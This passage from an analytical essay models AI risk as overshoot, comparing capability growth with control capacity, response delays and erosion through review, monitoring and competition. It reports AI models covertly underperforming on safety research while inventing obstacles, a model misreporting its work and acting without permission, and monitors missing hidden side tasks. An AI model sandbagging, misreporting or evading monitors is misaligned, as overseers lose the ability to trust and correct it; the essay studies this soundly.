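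The structure of Anthropic's own argument supports the same conclusion. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The argument therefore relies heavily on the problem being absent, and Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence for its absence inadequate. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case the safety of one model would be weak evidence about the next.

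The METR review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

METR had much better access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that AI systems take over AI research. METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, so crossing this threshold does not mean that the models had crossed a safety boundary. Still, it is a bad sign that two groups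 of specialists with access to confidential data could not agree on whether the threshold had been crossed. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic asked it to redact had multiple plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous risk report. It may have had good reason to, as fisheries scientists can when they learn more about what a cod stock can sustain, but a changing threshold makes it harder to say how close a model has come. The measurements have also become less informative. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research, but with noticeably less conviction, because its best tests for it had become too easy for the models.

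A developer can also overestimate its control capacity. According to the same commentary, Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse, and had to revise its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. During those months, the gap between capability and control was wider than Anthropic believed.

Ajeya Cotra thinks the problem goes beyond any single company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that researchers have not yet agreed on a way to measure how likely more powerful AI systems are to resist or escape human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

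The best outside judgement is that the most capable models Anthropic had in July 2026 were on the safe side of the boundary. That judgement covers only one developer's models and is several months old. It doesn't include an estimate of how far the models were from the boundary, and the reviewers who made it doubt that the available methods would detect a crossing.

### What happened to human review at one company

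Some parts of control capacity are easier to measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally checks before they take effect. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

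The company reached its target in the tenth month. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company in a given month. In their main estimate, AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. By the end, AI had written roughly 90 percent of the pull requests.

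The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. Human reviewers looked at 89 percent of pull requests before the change and 68 percent afterwards, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

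This is a rare case where the gap between demand and control can be calculated, because both are numbers of pull requests. The table converts the percentages into quantities, with the volume in early 2025 set to 100.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |

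People reviewed more code than before, so human control capacity grew, but too slowly to keep up. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. If automated review counts as control instead, control was catching up, because the number of pull requests without automated review fell from 81 to 50. Whether the gap widened therefore depends on how much control an AI review provides.

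Human reviews seem to have become shallower too. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Such approvals are not always careless, since good code may need no comment. But Sienicki and Sienicki argue that reviewers control a system only if they have usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. The first two are hard to provide when the workload doubles.

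So far He and colleagues have found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after AI-written code went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The company may have had more human review than it needed, or the AI tools may be adequate substitutes. There may also be damage that these measures don't show, since nobody undoes a change because of a flaw they haven't noticed. He and colleagues say the measures can miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

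The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit developers' spending on AI tools, so reviewers elsewhere may face a smaller increase. The study also did not look at AI systems that try to deceive their reviewers. It is still relevant to safety at AI developers, because Anthropic lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block harmful actions by models it uses internally. If AI also doubles the amount of code at such a company, that safeguard will weaken unless reviews can get faster without getting worse.

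### Whether capability raises the boundary

If more capable AI is also better at reviewing, monitoring and safety research, then growth in capability also raises control capacity, and the limit rises as AI approaches it. This would resemble the earlier model in which a population adds to its own carrying capacity.

The gap stops widening when

dC_control/dt ≥ dC_AI/dt

To see what this requires, suppose that people provide a fixed amount of control, A, and each unit of AI capability adds b units more. Turning a new model into working safeguards takes a time T, so

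C_control(t) = A + bC_AI(t − T)

Without a delay, the condition is simply that b is at least 1. If capability grows exponentially with a doubling time D, then capability a time T ago was smaller by a factor of 2^(T/D), and the condition becomes

b ≥ 2^(T/D)

| Delay, in doubling times | Control that each unit of capability must add |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit |
| 1 | 2 units |
| 2 | 4 units |
| 3 | 8 units |

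The delay matters so much because today's safeguards come from an earlier, weaker generation of AI. In the population model, a delay was harmless when the population was adding to its capacity, because growth stopped at each limit until the limit rose. Nothing similar stops AI capability from growing past a safety boundary.

The table assumes that capability grows exponentially on a scale that makes it comparable with control. If capability grows linearly on that scale, b only has to be at least 1, however long the delay, although a longer delay leaves a larger constant gap. Nobody has found the right scale, so nobody can say which case applies. The formula is more useful for identifying what to look for, which is how much control each advance in AI adds and how soon.

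There is some direct evidence that AI can do useful safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers on small models whose weights are public. The agents reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

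This is a strong result for b, since AI agents can work in large numbers and at all hours. If they do this kind of research better than specialists, control capacity need not depend on the number of specialists. They may also shorten T, because part of the delay is the time people take to try out ideas.

However, this result covers only failures that came with a measurement, so an agent could try a method, look at the score and try again. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the safety-relevant behaviour that evaluators have adequately assessed from the rest, and this kind of research reduces problems only in the part that someone can already measure. It does not find the unknown failures that worried METR's reviewers. AI has been less successful at that sort of task. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. It is also uncertain whether methods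 that work on small models will work on the most capable ones, where control matters most.

The agents also have to do the work as well as they can. OpenAI (2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to improve capabilities. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items with the safety description and about 16 percent with the capabilities description.

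If those rates held more generally, a developer who divided its AI labour equally between safety and capabilities would get about 60 percent more completed work on capabilities than on safety. The test covers only certain tasks, and a completed item is not a unit of control, so the figure can't be used directly in the formula. But it shows how b could be lower than a model's general ability suggests.

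The comparison with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more worrying because that model showed essentially no difference between the two descriptions. OpenAI found that the difference in GPT-6 Astra grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, but did not find the exact cause. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that b is not constant and that a more capable model can contribute less to safety work than its ability would allow.

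The drop in performance went together with ethical doubts the model had about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI does not portray it as an attempt to escape human control, and thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. An open refusal would also have been much easier to deal with, since researchers could have given the task to someone else. Instead they received poor work that looked like an honest attempt, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A developer in that position would overestimate how much control its AI systems were adding, and might release a more capable model while relying on safeguards that were worse than they seemed.

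The two findings are compatible. AI agents did well when a score showed whether they had succeeded, and OpenAI's model did badly on some tasks where its monitors could not easily tell a poor effort from a hard problem. How much control AI adds therefore depends partly on how well people can check its work, and the software company's review figures suggest that checking is already scarce. More AI labour can relieve this shortage if it makes results easier to check, for example by producing tests that a person can run, but it worsens the shortage if it mainly produces more research for people to read.

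The formula also assumes that developers release each improvement as soon as they have it. A developer that held back every new model until its safeguards were working would behave like the population that waits for its limit to rise. It could stay below the boundary with any positive b. Waiting would only slow progress if b were at least 1, but if b were below 1, capability would level off at a ceiling, as that population does. In both cases, the developer would have to know when the safeguards were good enough.

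## Delay: whether the response to AI risk comes too late

The third premise of the AI argument is that developers and governments correct course too late to keep capability from passing the safety boundary. The delay runs from the first usable sign of danger until the correction takes effect, and includes the time people need to notice the sign, decide what to do, and do it. Suppose evaluators take a month to find a dangerous behaviour in a model, managers take two weeks to agree on a remedy, and engineers take three months to build and test it. The delay is four and a half months, and deciding twice as fast would shorten it by only a week.

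Meadows and colleagues also count mistaken perceptions as delay, but these have no fixed length, since they last until somebody discovers them. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a risk modeller at the Future of Life Foundation, helps to separate such errors from other delays. Drawing on a book of the same name by Nancy Leveson of MIT, it lists what is needed to keep a process safe: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A regulator with accurate reports may lack the staff to work out what they imply, which is a failure of understanding. An AI agent that tampers with its own logs damages its developer's sensing. Quicker decisions would not have helped when OpenAI's monitors mostly missed one model's covertly poor work on safety research.

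Sienicki and Sienicki write the condition for a lag in control as

τ_capability < τ_response

Here τ_capability is the typical time between consequential changes to deployed AI systems, and τ_response is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. Suppose a change comes every two months and a response takes six. If people can work on several responses at once, about three changes will be in use without an adequate response at any time. If they can work on only one at a time, the backlog keeps growing, and after two years they will have dealt with four changes out of twelve.

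The inequality does not show that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and some changes are too small to matter. A developer can also postpone deployment until the response is ready, which makes τ_capability as long as τ_response. Like the original three causes of overshoot, the inequality leaves out the margin of safety.

In Hutchinson's equation, a delay longer than about half a doubling time causes overshoot. METR's January estimate of the recent doubling time for AI time horizons was 131 days. At that rate, a response would have to work within about 69 days to prevent overshoot, so the company that needs four and a half months would overshoot. A response that took more than about 300 days would lead to endless cycles.

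These numbers are only illustrative. A different index of capability would give a different doubling time, and the rule assumes that growth slows near the limit, but growth doesn't slow near a safety boundary. The time left to respond there depends on how early the warning comes. If it comes when capability is at half the boundary level, people have one doubling time, or 131 days. If it comes at an eighth, they have three doubling times, or 393 days, which is enough for a response that takes a year.

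### A model of how governments might limit AI

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp built a system dynamics model of how AI progress leads to regulation. The model has three layers: the technology and the market, the present and future harms that people perceive, and the political response, which limits AI capability in the first layer.

Several loops run through these layers:

- Capability feeds on itself, because each advance attracts investment and improves the tools for the next.
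- Safety research uses the same advances to increase control capacity, but those advances also give more power to systems that may be misaligned.
- Harms and loss of control create public grievance, which leads to regulation that slows capability. This is the main balancing loop.
- Economic dependence on AI pays for lobbying against limits, which allows more growth and more dependence.

Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and companies with an interest in AI obstruct it.

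The model puts every variable on a scale from 0 to 1. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it doesn't make the variables comparable. For capability, 1 stands for full artificial general intelligence, where many of the model's assumptions no longer hold, so the model is least reliable at the levels of capability that people worry about most.

Everything in the model also changes smoothly. It uses an average incident rate, so public grievance starts to build at once. In the real world, grievance tends to jump after a headline incident, so the model leaves out some delay. If serious incidents happen at random about once a year, there is a 37 percent chance that none happens in the first year, and a public that reacts only to incidents would do nothing in that time.

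The team's main finding is that each of the many steps on the path to regulation adds delay and loses some of the concern about AI risk. If five steps each pass on 80 percent of the concern they receive, only 33 percent reaches the end. The team therefore looks for ways to skip or shorten steps, or to strengthen the concern that is passed on. It suggests that transparency laws, which can seem too mild to matter, could be important if they help governments respond faster to an incident. A public that overreacts, or politicians who do more than voters demand, could make up for losses at other steps.

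### When a limiter stops growth

The team also built a much smaller model, with one growing capacity and one limiter. The team describes its behaviour in words, and the simplest equations that reproduce it are

C' = a(C − L)

L' = k(C − L)

C is the capacity, L is the limiter, and the primes stand for rates of change. Both rates depend on the gap, C − L. The constant a sets how fast the gap produces further growth, and k sets how fast people respond to it with restraint.

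Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap, G:

G' = (a − k)G, so G(t) = G₀e^((a − k)t)

If k is smaller than a, the gap grows exponentially and so does capacity. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity rises in a straight line. Only if k is larger than a does the gap shrink to nothing, and capacity then levels off at

C₀ + aG₀/(k − a)

A large limiter at the start therefore can't stop growth by itself unless it closes the gap completely. Otherwise the response has to strengthen faster than the growth does. The team correctly points out that starting values and the absolute speed of growth affect only when and at what level growth stops, not the shape of the curve. At a safety boundary, however, the level matters more than the shape. If k is only slightly larger than a, capacity levels off far above where it started, perhaps well past the boundary.

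These equations also leave out delay, since the limiter responds to the gap as it is now. Suppose it responds to the gap a time T ago instead:

L'(t) = kG(t − T)

The method used for Hutchinson's equation then gives the longest delay at which capacity still settles:

T = arccos(a/k)/√(k² − a²)

The table starts with a capacity of 10 and a limiter of 0. The doubling time is how long capacity would take to double with no limiter.

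| k divided by a | Capacity without delay | Longest delay at which it settles, in doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Grows exponentially | Never settles |
| 1 | Grows in a straight line | Never settles |
| 1.1 | Levels off at 110 | 1.35 |
| 1.5 | Levels off at 30 | 1.09 |
| 2 | Levels off at 20 | 0.87 |
| 3 | Levels off at 15 | 0.63 |

A stronger response stops growth at a lower level, but a shorter delay is then enough to make capacity swing ever more widely, much as the car dealer did worse when she made up her shortfalls faster. Some overshoot occurs at even shorter delays, starting at about a third of a doubling time when k is twice a. A public that overreacts may therefore help in the model without delay but cause these swings in the model with delay. For AI, the downward half of a swing would mean withdrawing systems that people already use, and governments probably would not do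 this as readily as the equations assume.

### What the model is for

The AI Safety Camp team uses its simulations to make its assumptions about cause and effect explicit, not to forecast. Assigning a number to every causal link exposed gaps in the team's thinking that prose had hidden. Someone who disagrees with a result can look for the link that produced it.

The team also reconsidered the model's logic whenever a run looked implausible, and corrected the model accordingly. That is a reasonable way to clarify beliefs, but it means a plausible run is not independent evidence for them.

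The larger gap is the lack of sensitivity analysis, which means varying the numbers to see whether the results change. The team postponed this because it had limited time and tools. The omission matters because changing k from 0.9a to 1.1a in the small model is enough to turn endless growth into growth with a ceiling. World3 had a similar weakness, since changing three numbers by 10 percent averted its collapse. Nobody knows to within 10 percent how strongly governments respond to AI risk, so the model can't show whether regulation will stop growth in time. It is more useful for showing that an adequate response has to be both strong and prompt.

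### Acting before the glass is full

In both of the team's models, people respond to a gap that has already opened or to harm they already perceive. If they act on a forecast instead, even a long delay doesn't have to cause overshoot. This is probably the best objection to the third premise. Moxnes (2012) explains it with a funnel and a glass in *The Tragedy of Overshoots*.

Overshoot comes from a delay combined with a rule that doesn't count what is already on its way. Someone filling a glass to 300 millilitres through a funnel might turn off the tap when the water in the glass reaches that mark. If the funnel still holds 50 millilitres, the glass ends up with 350. If she instead turns off the tap when the funnel and the glass together hold 300, the water takes just as long to run through, but the glass fills exactly to the mark.

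Moxnes finds the same structure in fishing, commodity prices, business investment and drinking, and thinks that people overshoot largely because they watch the current level and forget what is still on its way. In one experiment, high school students used a simulator to try to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.8 grams per litre. On average they overshot by 86 percent, reaching about 1.5. Their behaviour was explained well by a simple rule in which they drank according to the difference between the target and their current blood level, and ignored the alcohol still in the stomach.

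In another experiment, fishing boat owners, regulators and fishery researchers managed simulated fisheries. Each had exclusive rights, so no rival could take the fish they left in the sea. They still built over 60 percent more fishing capacity than was best for them, because profits were high and rising at the point when they should have stopped investing. Competition makes restraint harder, but this result suggests that responses to AI risk could come too late even without competition between companies.

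People can also learn foresight. Most people fill glasses without trouble because they have done it many times. Moxnes says drinkers learn more slowly because they don't know about the delay in the stomach and blame their mood or the type of alcohol instead. People have no repeated experience of global overshoot to learn from, so they have to rely on theory. AI is somewhere in between. Developers release new models often and get practice with small failures, but this prepares them for a large failure only if it resembles the small ones.

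In AI, the equivalent of the water in the funnel includes chips on order, models in training, and methods that researchers have discovered but not yet used. Some of this is easier to stop than water. A company can decide not to release a finished model, but it can't withdraw a published method or take away a rival's chips.

Acting early also requires knowing how early. If capability doubles every D days and a correction takes T days, people have to start when capability is at a fraction

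2^(−T/D)

of the boundary. With a doubling time of 131 days, a correction that takes three months has to start at about 62 percent of the boundary, and one that takes a year at about 14 percent. The students at least knew their target. Nobody has located the safety boundary for AI, and if it is half as high as people think, they lose one doubling time, or more than four months. They can allow for this by starting earlier, but then they have to accept the cost of slowing down when the danger may still be far away.

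### OpenAI's shelved model

Two decisions in 2026 show developers holding back before a catastrophe. In September, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes two ways in which the model did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

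OpenAI found the problem in testing and gave up a release that was days or weeks away, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that developers respond only after harm. However, the problem was probably easy to catch before release, because the model's faults showed up in tests and were worse than before. A model that behaved well only under testing would not have prompted the same response.

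The decision also came after OpenAI had already trained the model. Cancelling a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using what it has learned in the next model. Zeff reports that OpenAI would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. The decision is therefore little evidence that capability inside the company grew more slowly.

An earlier OpenAI statement shows how foresight and reaction can mix. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, gives two developments as the background to OpenAI's new safeguards. One was a security incident that had already happened, involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was an advance warning, in the form of preliminary evidence that a coming model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It is hard to say how much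 OpenAI would have done in response to the warning alone.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic acted earlier in the process, which in Moxnes's terms is turning down the tap before the glass is full. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic delayed it to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, and Amodei writes that "we undertook it proactively".

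Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects that include alignment. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That condition could matter more than the six-week delay because it ties the start of training to the state of the safeguards rather than a date, although Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied.

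A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished training other models and have plenty to do with them in the meantime. Outsiders can't easily check this. Another replied that, after such a public statement, someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. A third pointed out that moving so many researchers is costly, which is a fair reason to think the company meant it.

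Even a sincere six-week delay may have little effect on capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

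In the same model, a waiting period has larger effects. During this period, a developer may not use a new AI model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
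| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Those for the shorter wait assume that the developer maintains it while AI takes over research. Those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A waiting period does more than a single postponement because it slows every round of the loop in which models help build their successors. It also delays the process that produces growth, and in the population models that kind of delay did not cause overshoot.

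The six-week postponement may do more to narrow the gap between capability and control than the forecast delay of two or three days suggests. It gives Anthropic's safety staff six more weeks, and over 100 more people, before training starts. If they use the time well, control capacity could gain much more than capability loses. Nobody has published an estimate of that gain, so the forecast covers only the effect on capability.

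These decisions show that a late response is not inevitable, but whether the response is early enough depends on how long adequate safeguards take to develop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

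The difference is much larger than any of the delays so far. If adequate safeguards are a few months away, pauses of several weeks before each new model could be enough. If they are three years away, capability, as measured by time horizons, would double more than eight times in that period at the recent rate, and developers would need to slow down far more than either company has.

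## Erosion: whether falling behind weakens control further

The fourth premise of the AI argument is that falling behind weakens control capacity further. If so, a long enough delay can make catching up impossible, even after AI capability stops growing.

### Erosion in World3

In World3, food shortages speed up soil erosion because people respond by farming more intensively, with more fertiliser and machinery. In one 1972 run, Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources, added recycling that cut the need for new raw materials to a quarter, and cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter as well. Industry then grew until the farmland ran out, some of it lost to cities and some to erosion. Farming absorbed so much industrial output that investment fell and industry shrank.

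In World3, higher yields feed more people for a while, but the land soon loses its fertility and the collapse comes earlier, according to OpenModelica's documentation of a software version of the model (*SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.Scenario_5*). The next scenario therefore includes spending to protect the soil before the damage is done.

Pollution lowers the fertility of farmland too. In the 2004 run with doubled resources, it reduces harvests so much that farming needs huge investments to recover. Those investments have to come from the same industry that causes the pollution.

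Mining, which brings down the standard run, takes capital from the rest of industry. Leaving out idle factories, the equation for industrial output that WorldDynamics, another software version, lists amounts to

output = capital × (1 − f)/3

where f is the share of capital that goes into obtaining resources, and 3 is the capital needed per unit of yearly output. With $300 of capital, output is $95 when f is 5 percent and $50 when f is 50 percent. If a third of output goes back into capital, $50 of output replaces about $17 of capital a year, while about $21 wears out. Industry starts to shrink once f passes about 36 percent.

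Mining would use up the ore even in a world that never overshot, so soil and pollution are better models for AI. Erosion in the AI case would mean that the gap between capability and control itself reduces control capacity. Safeguards that look weak only because models have improved don't meet this condition. If a monitor catches the same tricks as last year but new models have learned others, capability has grown, and also counting that as a loss of control capacity would count the same change twice.

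### When a pause comes too late

Some invented numbers show how much erosion matters. Capability, C, starts at 1 and doubles every year. Control capacity, K, starts at 4 and gains 1 a year from research and hiring. Once capability is ahead, control capacity also loses 0.2 a year for each unit of the gap, G = C − K, so

dK/dt = 1 − 0.2G

Capability overtakes control capacity near year 2.75, when both are at about 6.8. Suppose developers freeze capability either half a year or a full year later. From then on, only control capacity changes, and

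dG/dt = 0.2G − 1

The gap shrinks if it is below 5 and grows if it is above 5.

| Years since the freeze | Gap, frozen after half a year | Control capacity | Gap, frozen after a year | Control capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

With the earlier freeze, the gap closes after about 3.3 years. With the later one, it never closes, and control capacity reaches zero after about nine and a half years, even though capability has stopped growing. Without erosion, control would have caught up after the later freeze too, in a little under six years.

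Control capacity is slightly higher at the start of the later freeze than at the start of the earlier one, so someone looking only at the safeguards would see no sign that the pause had come too late.

The tipping point is a gap of 5, where erosion removes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of control a year, as much as people add. In general, the tipping gap is the yearly gain in control divided by the yearly loss per unit of gap. The gap passes 5 about ten months after capability overtakes control. Halving the rate of erosion would double the tipping gap to 10, but capability is growing so fast that this would give people only about six more months.

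A pause that comes too late to work on its own can still succeed if people also withdraw some systems, which lowers capability, or rebuild control faster. At the start of the later freeze, adding about 1.3 units of control a year instead of 1 would be enough. If people waited another five years, they would need to add more than 1.7 units a year.

All of this assumes that the gap erodes control. For AI, the main ways this might happen are that monitoring gets worse, human skills fade, and competition lowers safety standards.

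### Monitoring

Monitors miss a lot, but there is much less evidence that falling behind makes them worse. In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, gathered some of the relevant figures for a mathematical model of whether people will keep control of AI development. In tests where AI agents try to hide a side task, monitors catch about 30 to 90 percent of the attempts, depending on whether they can read the agent's reasoning, use extra computing power, or ask follow-up questions. A developer could therefore lose much of its monitoring by building models whose reasoning nobody can read. That loss would be serious, but it would result from a design choice and could happen even if oversight had not fallen behind.

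Anthropic's published reports on its models include scores for misaligned behaviour from an automated audit. An older model's score tends to get worse when a newer version of the audit tests it. The model hasn't changed, so the earlier audits probably missed some of its misbehaviour. But the newer audits also use different AI judges, and a stricter judge would have the same effect. Either way, this is evidence that monitoring was incomplete, and if the new audits do find more, monitoring has improved.

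Computer security has a longer record of defenders facing opponents who adapt. EleutherAI cites figures showing that the share of intrusions organisations detect themselves has stayed near 43 percent for a decade, while the time to detection has fallen from about 205 days to about 11. Defenders still miss more than half of intrusions, but they haven't become worse at detecting them.

OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra comes closer to erosion. Developers increasingly use AI to build their safeguards, and this model did worse on some safety research in ways that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. If such work goes into the next monitor, one undetected failure makes later ones harder to detect, so falling behind causes people to fall further behind. OpenAI documented the poor work, but its effect on later monitors is an inference.

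### Human skill

The case that human skill will fade rests on argument. When AI produces more work than people can check, people hand more of the checking to AI. They get less practice, and new staff may never learn to check the work unaided. If the AI reviewers later prove unreliable, fewer people can take over from them. This would be true erosion, because a wider gap leads to more delegation. It could last a long time, since training an expert takes years.

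The software company that doubled its output with AI shows the first step. People there came to review a smaller share of code changes, but the median reviewer commented on as many changes as before and so had roughly as much practice in finding faults. The study did not measure reviewers' skill. Researchers could test it directly by planting the same kinds of errors in code every year and asking reviewers to find them without AI. Even if reviewers got worse at this, researchers would have to weigh the decline against what people and AI can find together, since skill in using AI can make up for lost skill in reviewing without it.

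### Safety standards under competition

The theory of how competition affects safety is much better developed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

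In a market above a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 20 to the winner, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner's system has a 30 percent chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. But if a firm drops out and a rival wins with an equally dangerous system, the firm's expected value is −30. Every firm therefore does better by trying to win, even though they would all prefer that nobody built AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model and argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment.

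In the Chicago model, more resources per firm always speed up AGI, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical size. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can reduce the danger because firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in such a market. A firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly can also lead its rivals to slow down.

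This is a good explanation of why standards might be low in a crowded race, but it isn't an erosion loop. The firms decide only once how to divide their resources, so nothing in the model makes them spend less on safety after control has fallen behind.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Once the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk can rise with the firm's distance above it.

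If the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study is a race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and restraint is. In between, both are possible. To see why danger can encourage restraint, suppose the yearly risk is a constant λ above the threshold. Two equally advanced firms at the threshold then earn at least as much by keeping pace with safety as by racing forever if

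λ ≥ (1 − g)p

where p is the rate at which profits grow when both advance at full speed. If p is 10 percent a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the risk has to be at least 5 percent a year. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a 4 percent yearly risk of a disaster that also harmed everyone else would not be enough to make them prefer restraint.

The restrained equilibrium has something like a tipping gap. Firms that are level with each other pause when they are slightly above the safety threshold, but race when they are far above it. If safety advances by 0.5 units a year, a pause that starts 0.5 units above the threshold lasts one year, and one that starts 5 units above it lasts ten. Existing systems remain dangerous throughout the pause, so the firms have less to gain from a long one. In the earlier example, a late pause failed because control kept eroding,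 whereas here safety keeps improving at the same speed but the firms lose their reason to pause. Hiding capabilities until deployment also makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Competition can also cancel out an improvement in safety. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, explains a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which a breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance. Firms respond by building more powerful and riskier systems, and may end up with as much risk as before. This doesn't happen if they are already close to the highest performance they can reach, because they have little room to build more powerful systems.

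In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that a race to the bottom on safety is unlikely. A company that cuts safety work to win may cause a disaster or lose to its rival anyway. Ord thinks both companies would do better with arrangements such as choosing at random which one drops out, or agreeing to publish safety research. The disagreement is partly about whether companies can make such agreements and trust one another to keep them.

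The evidence from developers' behavior is mixed. Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally, but it later delayed training a model, and OpenAI shelved one. According to Fudenberg and Koh, in September 2026 the leaders of several American AI companies supported slowing frontier AI development. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies can have a selfish reason to support a slowdown, since common rules reduce the pressure on each of them to cut safety. Competition could plausibly keep safety standards low, but these events don't show standards falling faster as the gap widens, which an erosion loop would require.

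### EleutherAI's model of oversight

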